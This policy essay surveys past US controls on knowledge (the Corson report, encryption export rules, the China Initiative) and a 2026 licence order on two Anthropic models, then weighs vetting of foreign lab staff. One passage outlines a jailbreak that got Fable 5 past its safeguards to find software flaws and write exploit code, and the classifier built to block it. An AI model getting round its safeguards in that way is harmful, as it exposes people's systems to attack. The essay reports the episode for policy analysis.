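By the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting Western technology on a huge scale. A National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined whether open science was contributing to this. The panel heard secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and military intelligence before publishing *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually known as the Corson report.

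Six members with the highest security clearances saw more and wrote an unclassified summary. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) estimate in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* that the Soviet Union had perhaps 100,000 people sifting and distributing unclassified technical material from the West and Japan. They cite a senior intelligence official who linked Soviet and East European intelligence services to about 70 per cent of the militarily useful technology acquired from the West. The Soviet bloc had obtained hundreds of machines for making and testing chips.

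Yet the panel saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had caused a serious military loss. The damaging losses came through equipment sales, spying, illegal trade and resale by third countries. Officials reported abuses by visiting scientists, such as straying from an agreed field of study, but the panel could not connect any of these to an improvement in a Soviet weapon.

The evidence had large gaps, as the National Academies acknowledged. To show that a leak had done harm, an analyst would have to trace the information from the attempt to get it, through its transfer and absorption into Soviet technology, to a gain in military strength. The agencies knew a lot about the attempts but little about the gains. They had only just begun to study the problem systematically, and had concentrated on larger leaks than open science. The finding is still informative, because officials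 who wanted tighter controls had good reason to show the panel their best examples.

The United States already had a more selective tool than a ban. A government committee screened exchange visits from communist countries and formally reviewed about 7 per cent of them. It judged that about a third of the reviewed visits, or roughly 2 per cent of all those screened, posed significant problems, and it usually proposed changing a visit rather than refusing it. Its judgements depended on how well officials understood research. Deutch and colleagues found that some intelligence officers regarded heavy library use as suspicious, a criterion that most American researchers would also meet.

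The Corson panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security through secrecy. It reasoned that a country stays ahead by making discoveries faster than its rivals, and that scientists do this best when they can read and criticise each other's work. Controls meant to stop Soviet scientists would also slow American ones, leave more errors uncorrected, and drive the best students away from the restricted fields, which would be the ones most important to the military. The panel gave the transistor as an example. American developers shared information about it freely in the early 1950s, and the country went on to dominate electronics. Rivals could read the same information, so the American lead must have depended on something besides the knowledge itself, such as strong companies and plenty of engineers.

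The panel recommended leaving most university research unrestricted, classifying a few projects, and allowing limited controls on a small number in between. It worried most about know-how, the practical skill of making something work, and gave the example of a recipe for manufacturing microelectronics. A visitor could learn such a recipe by working beside the experts for months, but seldom from a paper or a brief conversation.

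Gladstone's sources on today's AI labs believe the opposite, that one expert could explain a valuable training method to another in ten minutes. Both views may be right, but about different secrets. A single trick for training a model more cheaply may be easy to explain, while running a training job on tens of thousands of chips without wasting weeks on faults probably takes experience. Labs would do better to limit who hears about the trick and who works on the training job.

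President Reagan's administration turned the panel's main conclusion into policy with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), signed in September 1985. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985) covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government should classify the work, preferably before awarding the money. This rule is simpler than the panel's because it leaves out the intermediate category.

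Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone after a debate that had run since 1976. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned of a loophole that could still let the administration impose controls. The directive does allow restrictions under other laws, including export controls. It has still lasted, and the Defense Department later told its agencies to follow it, in a memo reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

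In practice the government has applied the part of the rule that favours openness more fully than the part about classification. Donovan points out that the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), two of the main funders of university research, have no officials who can classify new information as secret. They have to refer it to another agency, which he says almost never happens. He also quotes an estimate by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, that security for classified work on a campus could add $1 million to $3 million a year to a research programme that costs about the same.

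The directive gives little protection to a frontier lab's secret work. Its definition excludes proprietary research, which is most of what these labs now do, and private investors, rather than federal grants, fund that work. The panel's case for openness is also weaker for a method that a lab won't publish anyway, since outside scientists can't correct or build on it. The argument applies better to the lab's own staff, because a lab that stops its foreign researchers from talking to their American colleagues loses some of the criticism that the panel thought kept American science ahead.

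### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition, because the government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign communications. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys that American customers could use have more than 300 trillion trillion times as many. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message with a 40-bit key in eight days, using idle time on ordinary workstations.

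Strong encryption spread abroad anyway. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but never charged him. The rules treated printed books more leniently than software, so PGP's supporters printed the code of a later version, shipped the books to Europe and scanned the pages back into a computer.

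Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the idea. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that programmers exchange ideas through source code, the form of a program that people write and read, so requiring a licence was censorship before publication. A federal judge agreed, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in May 1999 by two votes to one.

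The appeals court withdrew its ruling in order to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so the case never produced a binding answer. Even the withdrawn ruling covered only source code, and it relied on people being able to read such code. A lab that publishes a paper or a training program could make Bernstein's argument, but it would be harder to make for model weights, because people don't write out a trillion numbers to express an idea.

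Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the encryption controls failed, and blame academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. The controls did fail to keep strong encryption from foreign governments or careful criminals, who could get PGP. But many ordinary people abroad used the weakened versions of American browsers for several years, which presumably made some spying easier. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

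Open-weight models resemble the encryption program PGP, because anyone can copy them and no government can recall them. An unreleased model differs because its developer can still keep it off the internet, whereas mathematicians around the world already understood the principles of encryption. It also takes a good deal of computing power to run, while PGP ran on a home computer.

### The China Initiative

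In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign to find and prosecute people who stole trade secrets or spied on American companies for China. It was also meant to counter "non-traditional collectors", FBI director Christopher Wray's term for researchers and graduate students who might gather technology for Beijing. It is the closest precedent for a policy that targets scientists because of their links to a particular country.

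The initiative included two kinds of case. Some accused people of stealing secrets, sometimes for the Chinese state. Others, known as research integrity cases, accused academics of hiding Chinese posts or funding, usually on applications for federal grants. An academic could be guilty of this without having taken anything secret. The Justice Department never published a full definition of a China Initiative case. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77, of which only about a quarter included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that Linwei Ding was later convicted of breaking.

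The academic cases were few compared with the stated threat. Wray told Congress in April 2021 that the FBI had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases with links to the Chinese government. By that September, the initiative had led to 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions, according to department statistics in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the report (2021) noted that the government had offered no evidence of economic espionage in any of those four. The 2,000 investigations covered the whole economy and many were still in progress, so a success rate can't be calculated from these figures.

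These cases show how much the charges and results varied:

| Defendant | Accusation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yanjun Xu, Chinese intelligence officer | Trying to steal aircraft engine technology | Convicted in November 2021, later sentenced to 20 years |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard chemist | Lying about his ties to China and hiding income | Convicted in December 2021 |
| Juan Tang and four other visiting researchers | Hiding military service on visa applications | Charges dropped in July 2021 |
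| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee engineer | Hiding ties to a Chinese university | Acquitted in September 2021 |
| Gang Chen, MIT engineer | Hiding ties to Chinese institutions | Charges dropped in January 2022 |
| Simon Ang, University of Arkansas engineer | 59 counts | Pleaded guilty to one count of lying to the FBI; the other 58 dropped |

The Xu case shows that China's intelligence service was trying to steal technology and that American prosecutors could prove it. The collapse of so many academic cases is harder to defend. In Chen's case, prosecutors told the court that they could "no longer meet" their burden of proof, according to Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022). By then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. Law360's *'Overheated'* describes documents showing that some people inside the FBI had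 doubted whether the five visiting researchers had broken the law.

Even when the government won a verdict, the case did not always involve secrets. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) distinguishes clear cases of technology theft from what looked like minor administrative offences. It cites Emily Weinstein, an analyst at CSET, who wanted the Justice Department to separate research integrity from espionage. A university or funding agency can deal with an incomplete form by having it corrected or withdrawing a grant. Grouping such cases with spying makes it hard to tell how much spying there was.

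The department ended the initiative in February 2022 and said it would adopt a strategy that also covered other countries. Matt Olsen, its head of national security, said that grouping the cases together had fed "a harmful perception that the department applies a lower standard" to conduct linked to China, but he did not say that the threat had ended.

### What the investigations did to scientists

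In 2018 NIH, which funds much of American medical research, began its own inquiries into scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. By July 2021 these had covered at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90 per cent of the cases involved China. The inquiries were less likely than the China Initiative to lead to prison, but they often ended careers. According to Donovan, 119 scientists lost their jobs, almost half of those investigated.

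*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports how scientists responded, based on a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want to avoid applying, which matters for AI. Yet 89 per cent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

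These answers probably exaggerate the fear. Xie and colleagues could not draw a random sample, and frightened scientists had more reason to respond, particularly as the survey was run for a group founded in reaction to Chen's arrest. They warn of this bias. The fear also had causes other than the China Initiative. Among the scientists who felt unsafe, about as many cited anti-Asian violence (65 per cent) as government investigations (67 per cent). Those who thought about leaving would not necessarily leave, since leaving is much harder.

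Xie and colleagues therefore also looked at actual moves, using the addresses authors gave on more than 2.3 million papers. They compared the number of Chinese-origin scientists returning from the United States to China each year with the average for 2005 to 2010. By 2018 the number was already four or five times that average among junior scientists, and three or four times among experienced ones. By 2021 it had reached five or six times the average, except in the life sciences.

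On these rounded figures, returns by junior scientists rose at about the same average yearly pace after 2018 as before, while returns by experienced scientists rose more than twice as fast. The initiative may therefore have pushed out some established researchers, but people had been returning to China for better jobs long before it began, and the pandemic disrupted the later years. The returnees were also a very small share of all Chinese-origin scientists in America.

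Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied the scientists who stayed as well as those who left. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had co-authored papers with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had foreign co-authors from other countries but none from China. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed after the NIH inquiries began. If the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, any extra change in the first group is the effect of the inquiries.

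Scientists with Chinese co-authors averaged 384 citations for each year's papers before the inquiries and 147 afterwards, while the comparison group's average fell from 114 to 48. Both fell because newer papers had less time to collect citations. But the average for scientists with Chinese co-authors fell to 38 per cent of its earlier level and the comparison group's fell to 42 per cent, a relative loss of about 9 per cent for the first group. After adjusting for earlier productivity and other differences, Jia and colleagues put the loss at 10.5 per cent.

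The number of papers in medical and life-science journals fell by only 2.1 per cent, or about one paper per scientist every eight years. The main loss was therefore in the attention the papers received, which need not mean the research got worse.

The pandemic is the most obvious alternative explanation for the gap, since it cut travel to China more than to many other places. Jia and colleagues answer that the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic started, and that fields which depended more on NIH money and Chinese partners suffered more. Twelve scientists they interviewed described losing grants, students and collaborators, and avoiding new projects with China. These findings make it credible that the inquiries had an effect, but the inquiries coincided with wider tensions that included the China Initiative, and Jia and colleagues cannot fully separate the effects of the inquiries from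 those of the tensions.

Chinese research seems to have suffered too. The fields most affected in the United States grew more slowly in China, relative to 48 other countries. This is only a correlation, and it does not show whether the American lead grew or shrank.

A separate analysis of all NIH-funded papers, *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health*, found a milder change. The share with a co-author abroad rose from 30.1 per cent in 2014 to 34.1 per cent in 2018, then fell to 31.9 per cent in 2023. American medical researchers continued to work with colleagues abroad, although a total for all countries can hide a larger fall in work with one country.

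### The defenders' reply

Supporters of a firm policy can answer that these studies measure only the harm it does. Publication databases don't show thefts that fear of arrest prevented or thefts that nobody noticed. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) argues that China runs an elaborate espionage system that combines hacking, dishonest insiders and collaboration used as a cover for transferring technology. On that view, a 10 per cent loss of citations might be acceptable if it protected a few important secrets.

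Failed prosecutions do not prove that the defendants were innocent either. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study of cases under the Economic Espionage Act, found differences in outcomes suggesting that the Justice Department may charge innocent people of Asian descent more often than others, but it acknowledges that its data could not rule out a real rise in spying.

Counts of known incidents have the same ambiguity. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists about ten a year from 2010 to 2020, up from four a year in the previous decade, but cautions that the government had also become more willing to name China publicly.

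The best evidence of deterrence comes from the arrests of the visiting researchers in 2020. That December, John Demers, then the department's head of national security, said that more than 1,000 researchers affiliated with the Chinese military had since left the country. If so, the arrests changed behaviour on a large scale. But he did not show how many had stolen anything, and some may have left because they expected to face charges whatever they had done.

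Deterrence also works best when only wrongdoers are punished. A scientist who sees colleagues arrested over paperwork can protect herself by dropping her Chinese partners, avoiding federal grants or moving abroad, none of which makes secrets safer. A trained spy may fill in the forms perfectly. The benefits are hard to measure, as the defenders say, so it is impossible to say whether the China Initiative did more good than harm overall. But that does not explain why so many of its academic cases concerned disclosure rather than theft.

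### Where controls held

Controls worked best when a rival needed a scarce physical input as well as the knowledge, and worst when the knowledge was already public.

| Control | What a rival needed besides the knowledge | What happened | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrecy | Uranium or plutonium, and large plants | The design leaked within a few years, but materials still slowed the Soviet Union and later kept most countries out | Closed models that need many advanced chips |
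| Limits on open science, which NSDD-189 largely rejected | Skilled people and equipment | The Corson panel found no serious military loss from open science | Published AI research |
| Encryption controls | An ordinary computer | The software spread, and the government gave up most of the rules by 2000 | Open-weight models, especially small ones |
| China Initiative | Varied from case to case | Some real spies convicted, many academic cases dropped, scientists alarmed | Limits on foreign staff |

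This pattern rests on a handful of famous cases, and treaties and political choices also helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Controls on physical inputs can also fail. The Soviet Union obtained hundreds of chip-making machines despite an embargo that the United States coordinated with its allies through a committee called COCOM. Uranium also stays scarce, while the computing power needed to match a given AI model falls as methods and chips improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods alone halve the computing power needed about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips to train would need about 1,250 two years later, so chip controls would delay a rival from matching any one model but wouldn't prevent it.

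Restricting allies backfired in more than one of these cases. Britain built its own bomb after the Americans shut it out. Something similar happened with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the signal for civilians, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China developed their own systems, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put at tens of billions of dollars. Russia and China would probably have wanted their own anyway, for military reasons. The European system is the better example, because most of the countries that paid for it were American allies.

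## The June 2026 order against foreign access, and vetting as an alternative

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government required a licence for any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers, to use two of the company's models. This appears to have been the first American export control on particular AI models rather than on the chips that run them. The usual alternative to a rule based on nationality is vetting, in which a lab employs foreigners but checks those with access to its most valuable secrets.

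### From release to shutdown and back

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards meant to stop people from using it to attack computers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

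At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026), he told the company to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models, and threatened it with criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied to foreigners everywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States.

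Anthropic could not cut off only foreign nationals because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A billing address may show which country a customer lives in, but not whether someone in Chicago is a citizen, a permanent resident or a visiting student. The company therefore switched off both models for all users, but kept its older models available.

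Lutnick loosened the rule on 26 June in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He exempted approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

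| Dates | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Open to the public | Selected partners | Could use both |
| 12–26 June | Off for all users | Off for all users | Needed a licence for either |
| 26–30 June | Off for all users | Approved US organisations | Could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5 |
| From 1 July | Open to the public | Approved US organisations, with more to follow | Could use both |

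For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not the version with more. This makes sense if the government was worried about how many unknown people could use Fable 5, but it is hard to explain if it saw the engineers themselves as the danger.

### The jailbreak and the government's reasons

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak as a narrow trick that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and argued that applying the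 same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that several weaker ones found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the code for exploiting one of them. If that is right, a ban on foreign users did not keep this particular ability from China. But Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale, and the government has not published its own analysis.

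Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, says he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He did not say what those services might do with them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He declined to confirm a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said officials had evaluated the risk themselves, and that the department's AI testers at CAISI do such assessments.

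The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) collects several press accounts. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had told Dario Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Axios reported that officials had asked Anthropic to delay the release and that it declined. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Another official told Axios that the shutdown was meant to last until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps a few weeks.

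These reasons call for different remedies. A faulty safeguard needs repair. A government that needs time to protect its systems has to delay the release for everybody, since an American criminal can attack those systems too. Only the fear of foreign intelligence services is a reason to restrict access by nationality, and a service could still get around the restriction by using an American's account or buying access through a reseller, as Anthropic says the Chinese labs did when they copied Claude.

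The controls ended after Anthropic repaired the safeguard. It trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for forbidden requests, and says this blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. No published part of the settlement required Anthropic to check its users' nationality.

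### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's agency, can send to tell a single company that it needs a licence. The letter is private. Kessler told the committee that sending one does not require the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two powers that Lutnick claimed. The first, from a 2018 law, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second applies where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts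 that the models' reported hacking skills give a factual basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for applying the power to every foreign person in the world. That would include users such as Canadian hospitals, which are unlikely to give Russian military intelligence access to the models.

The most disputed step was to treat the use of a running model as an export. A customer in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives only the answer, while the model's weights and source code stay on its servers. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a question releases neither. BIS itself explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not, on its own, a release. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also told companies that letting foreigners use software over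 the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

The government's best reply is that a customer can still copy part of the model's ability by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do that with a lot of effort, yet the rule on deemed exports leaves object code out. The comparison is good but incomplete, because distillation may be much easier than rebuilding a large program by hand. Still, copying a model takes hundreds of thousands of its answers, which would justify limits on bulk collection better than a ban that applies from a foreigner's first question.

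Another theory, which the essay credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a single answer can be controlled technology. Giving a foreigner a model's explanation of how to make a part that already needs an export licence could itself be an export. This avoids the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But the theory would cover only answers of that kind, while Lutnick's order also covered ordinary uses, such as a foreigner getting help with a recipe.

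Anthropic had a possible defence in an exemption for software that a company has widely disseminated. This defence is hard to reconcile with the objection about release, because if customers never receive the model when they use it, Anthropic can hardly claim to have disseminated it to them.

Congress was already considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power today. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power. Members of the House also questioned the order's legal basis in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

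Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, before the court had decided whether the government had the authority to impose them, so the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path in the president's order of 2 June. Labs may therefore feel some pressure to follow it.

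The legal objections to restricting access are stronger for foreign customers than for foreign researchers. An engineer who handles model weights receives the technology itself, which the Harvard Law Review essay says is probably a release. The main obstacle to restricting her is that no rule lists weights as a controlled item. The Biden administration wrote one in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. A government that wanted to require licences for foreign staff could therefore strengthen its legal position by publishing a new rule. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could add models to a temporary control category, with technical thresholds that every lab could read in advance.

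### What the shutdown cost

Most accounts of the order's effects describe the disruption without estimating its cost. Anthropic said it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Some users were defending computer networks, and more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without notice and had no remedy under their contracts.

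Nearly a week later, many Anthropic employees said they still did not understand the reasons for the order, NDTV reported, citing the New York Times. Foreign engineers could not use models they had helped to build. The interruption was probably too short to do much damage to research, and nobody has published evidence that researchers left because of it.

Other labs worried that they would be next. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* described fears of a crackdown on foreign talent. According to its account, as relayed by The State of AI, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* predicted that a general rule like this would make frontier models unprofitable, and perhaps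 illegal to develop, because so many foreigners work on them. That would follow only if the government rarely granted licences, and the order ended too soon to show how often it would have.

The order also gave allies a reason to depend less on American labs. President Macron spoke to Amodei at the G7 summit in Evian, France, that month. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the leaders did not discuss the order when they met the heads of the labs. It predicts that the shutdown will strengthen demands for home-grown models. The European Commission had just proposed measures on technological sovereignty, and a group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, had announced plans for a sovereign frontier model.

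Projects of that size take far longer than two weeks to plan, so the order cannot have caused them, but it gave their supporters an example that was hard to dismiss. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries could afford to keep up, because the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. At the lower rate, if training one costs $1 billion today, it would cost $8 billion in three years. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers and keep open-weight models in reserve.

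Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and that Huawei promotes DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI does not attribute either development to the June order. But if customers respond to American restrictions by switching to Chinese models, the restrictions will help the Chinese AI industry, which they were meant to hold back.

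RUSI objects mainly to how the United States decides on restrictions, and less to restriction itself. The European Union's AI Act is a public law that lets officials demand access to a model and evaluate it. Under the American order of 2 June, the government uses a classified threshold to decide which models it will inspect before release. That secrecy prevents companies from knowing whether their models are close to the threshold and allies from knowing which models they might lose access to.

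### The argument over foreign staff

None of the public reasons for the June order involved misconduct by a foreign employee. The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff because American export law treats them the same as foreign customers. The episode is therefore not evidence of whether foreign researchers are dangerous.

The Information, as cited in Just Security, reported that members of the administration had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the 2 June order. In January, eleven senators had asked for a ban on Chinese citizens in the Energy Department's laboratories.

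The argument resumed in October, when the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan. Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post story, reports that Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued that the industry should concentrate on hiring American citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of being extremely naive about foreign espionage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in the same story that countries other than China also have a motive to steal the technology, because theft is the fastest and cheapest way to advance. If he is right, a rule that excluded only Chinese citizens would miss many possible thieves.

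Amy Kremer of Humans First told Fox News Digital that nobody has to steal a whole model, because a spy can learn what a company is working on and who its partners are, Mint reported. This is true, and guarding only the weights would not prevent it. But employees who are citizens could leak the same information, and Kremer offered no figures on whether foreigners do so more often.

OpenAI took nearly the opposite view of foreign AI workers. In April, Katrina Mulligan of its national security team called them a national strategic asset and asked for a faster route to citizenship for them. She said that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not American citizens, that some were Chinese, and that only half of the world's 300 leading AI researchers were American. OpenAI has an interest in easier hiring, but the studies of researchers' careers also found that much of America's talent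 came from abroad.

A researcher who became a permanent resident or citizen under Mulligan's proposal would immediately stop being a foreign person under export law, though she would still have the same friends and the same parents in Shanghai. That is a good reason to doubt that the "foreign person" category measures risk. A more secure status might still reduce the risk a little, since a researcher who can stay permanently has more to lose in America and less need of another government's help.

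### Khawam and Schnabel's plan

In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel reject both exclusion and inaction, and argue that every lab whose foreign staff might reach controlled information should adopt a technology control plan. Such a plan sets out in writing which staff may reach controlled technology and under what safeguards. Arms makers, chip companies and universities have used these plans for decades. BIS looks for six elements in them: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

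The lab would begin by sorting jobs according to the harm that someone in each could do. It would then match the depth of the check to the job:

| What the employee can do | What the lab checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status, and whether the person is on a government restriction list |
| Question unreleased models, or test them for hacking or weapons skills | Contacts with countries of concern |
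| Move raw model weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, foreign influence and money troubles, with checks repeated over time |

For the middle level, Khawam and Schnabel borrow from arms export rules, which let certain companies share technical data with a foreign employee after checking for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business ties, and other conduct that suggests the employee might pass the data on. The strictest level adapts the government's guidelines for security clearance decisions. The draft SL5 standard also ties the strictness of vetting to the level of access.

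In principle this vetting judges people by what they do, but it can still exclude them by nationality. A researcher from Chengdu who phones her mother every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese citizen, while an American colleague with no family abroad has none, even if he is deep in debt and angry with his employer. A lab that merely counted contacts would exclude most Chinese researchers while claiming to have judged each on her merits. To avoid this, it has to ask who the contacts are and whether they could put pressure on the researcher.

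Khawam and Schnabel also want labs to record what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. In most industries, companies protect technical files by recording who opened them, but a powerful model can write controlled information that no file contained. A log helps investigators after a leak and may discourage one. The lab would have to protect the log as carefully as the model, because the recorded answers would also be worth stealing.

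The plan works best where few people need access. Like the SL5 draft, it does less to protect ideas, which researchers can carry in their heads. Khawam and Schnabel's evidence is mainly that other industries already use such plans, and they do not report how many thefts the plans have prevented.

Their article is about foreign persons, as export law requires. The same levels would work better for catching insiders if they applied to everyone, since Linwei Ding was a permanent resident and therefore not a foreign person under that law.

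### How many of the flags would be right

Any check will flag some innocent people. How much this matters depends on how rare foreign agents are among those checked. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 5 are foreign agents, and uses a check that flags 80 per cent of agents and 2 per cent of everyone else. These figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. The check would flag 4 of the 5 agents and about 100 of the other 4,995 employees, so only 4 of the roughly 104 people flagged would be agents.

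Now suppose the lab applies the check only to the 100 people who can access the weights, and one of them is an agent.

| | All staff | Staff with access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 5,000 | 100 |
| Agents among them | 5 | 1 |
| Agents flagged | 4 | 0.8 on average |
| Innocent people flagged | About 100 | About 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 4% | About 29% |

About three in ten flags in the small group are correct, compared with one in 26 across the whole company. The improvement comes from the assumption that agents are ten times as common in the small group, at one in 100 rather than one in 1,000. This is plausible, since a spy would try to get close to the weights. If agents were as rare in the small group as in the whole company, only about 4 per cent of its flags would be correct.

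Even if this assumption is wrong, the smaller group has an advantage, because a lab can investigate two or three people carefully and fairly. If it had to investigate 104, it might be tempted to move them all to other work, and the surveys taken after the China Initiative suggest how their colleagues would react.

A second check would help if it used different information. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, it would again flag about 3 of the 4 agents and 2 of the 100 innocent people flagged in the whole company. More than half of the remaining suspects would then be agents, although about two of the original five would have been missed. In practice, two checks often use the same facts, such as travel and family, so they would tend to be wrong about the same people.

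Excluding all foreign persons can be seen as a very crude check. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 employees are foreign persons, including 4 of the 5 agents. A ban removes those 4 agents, as many as the check found, but misses the fifth, who is a citizen. It also removes 1,996 innocent people, about twenty times as many as the check wrongly flagged, and they lose their jobs or their access rather than facing an interview.

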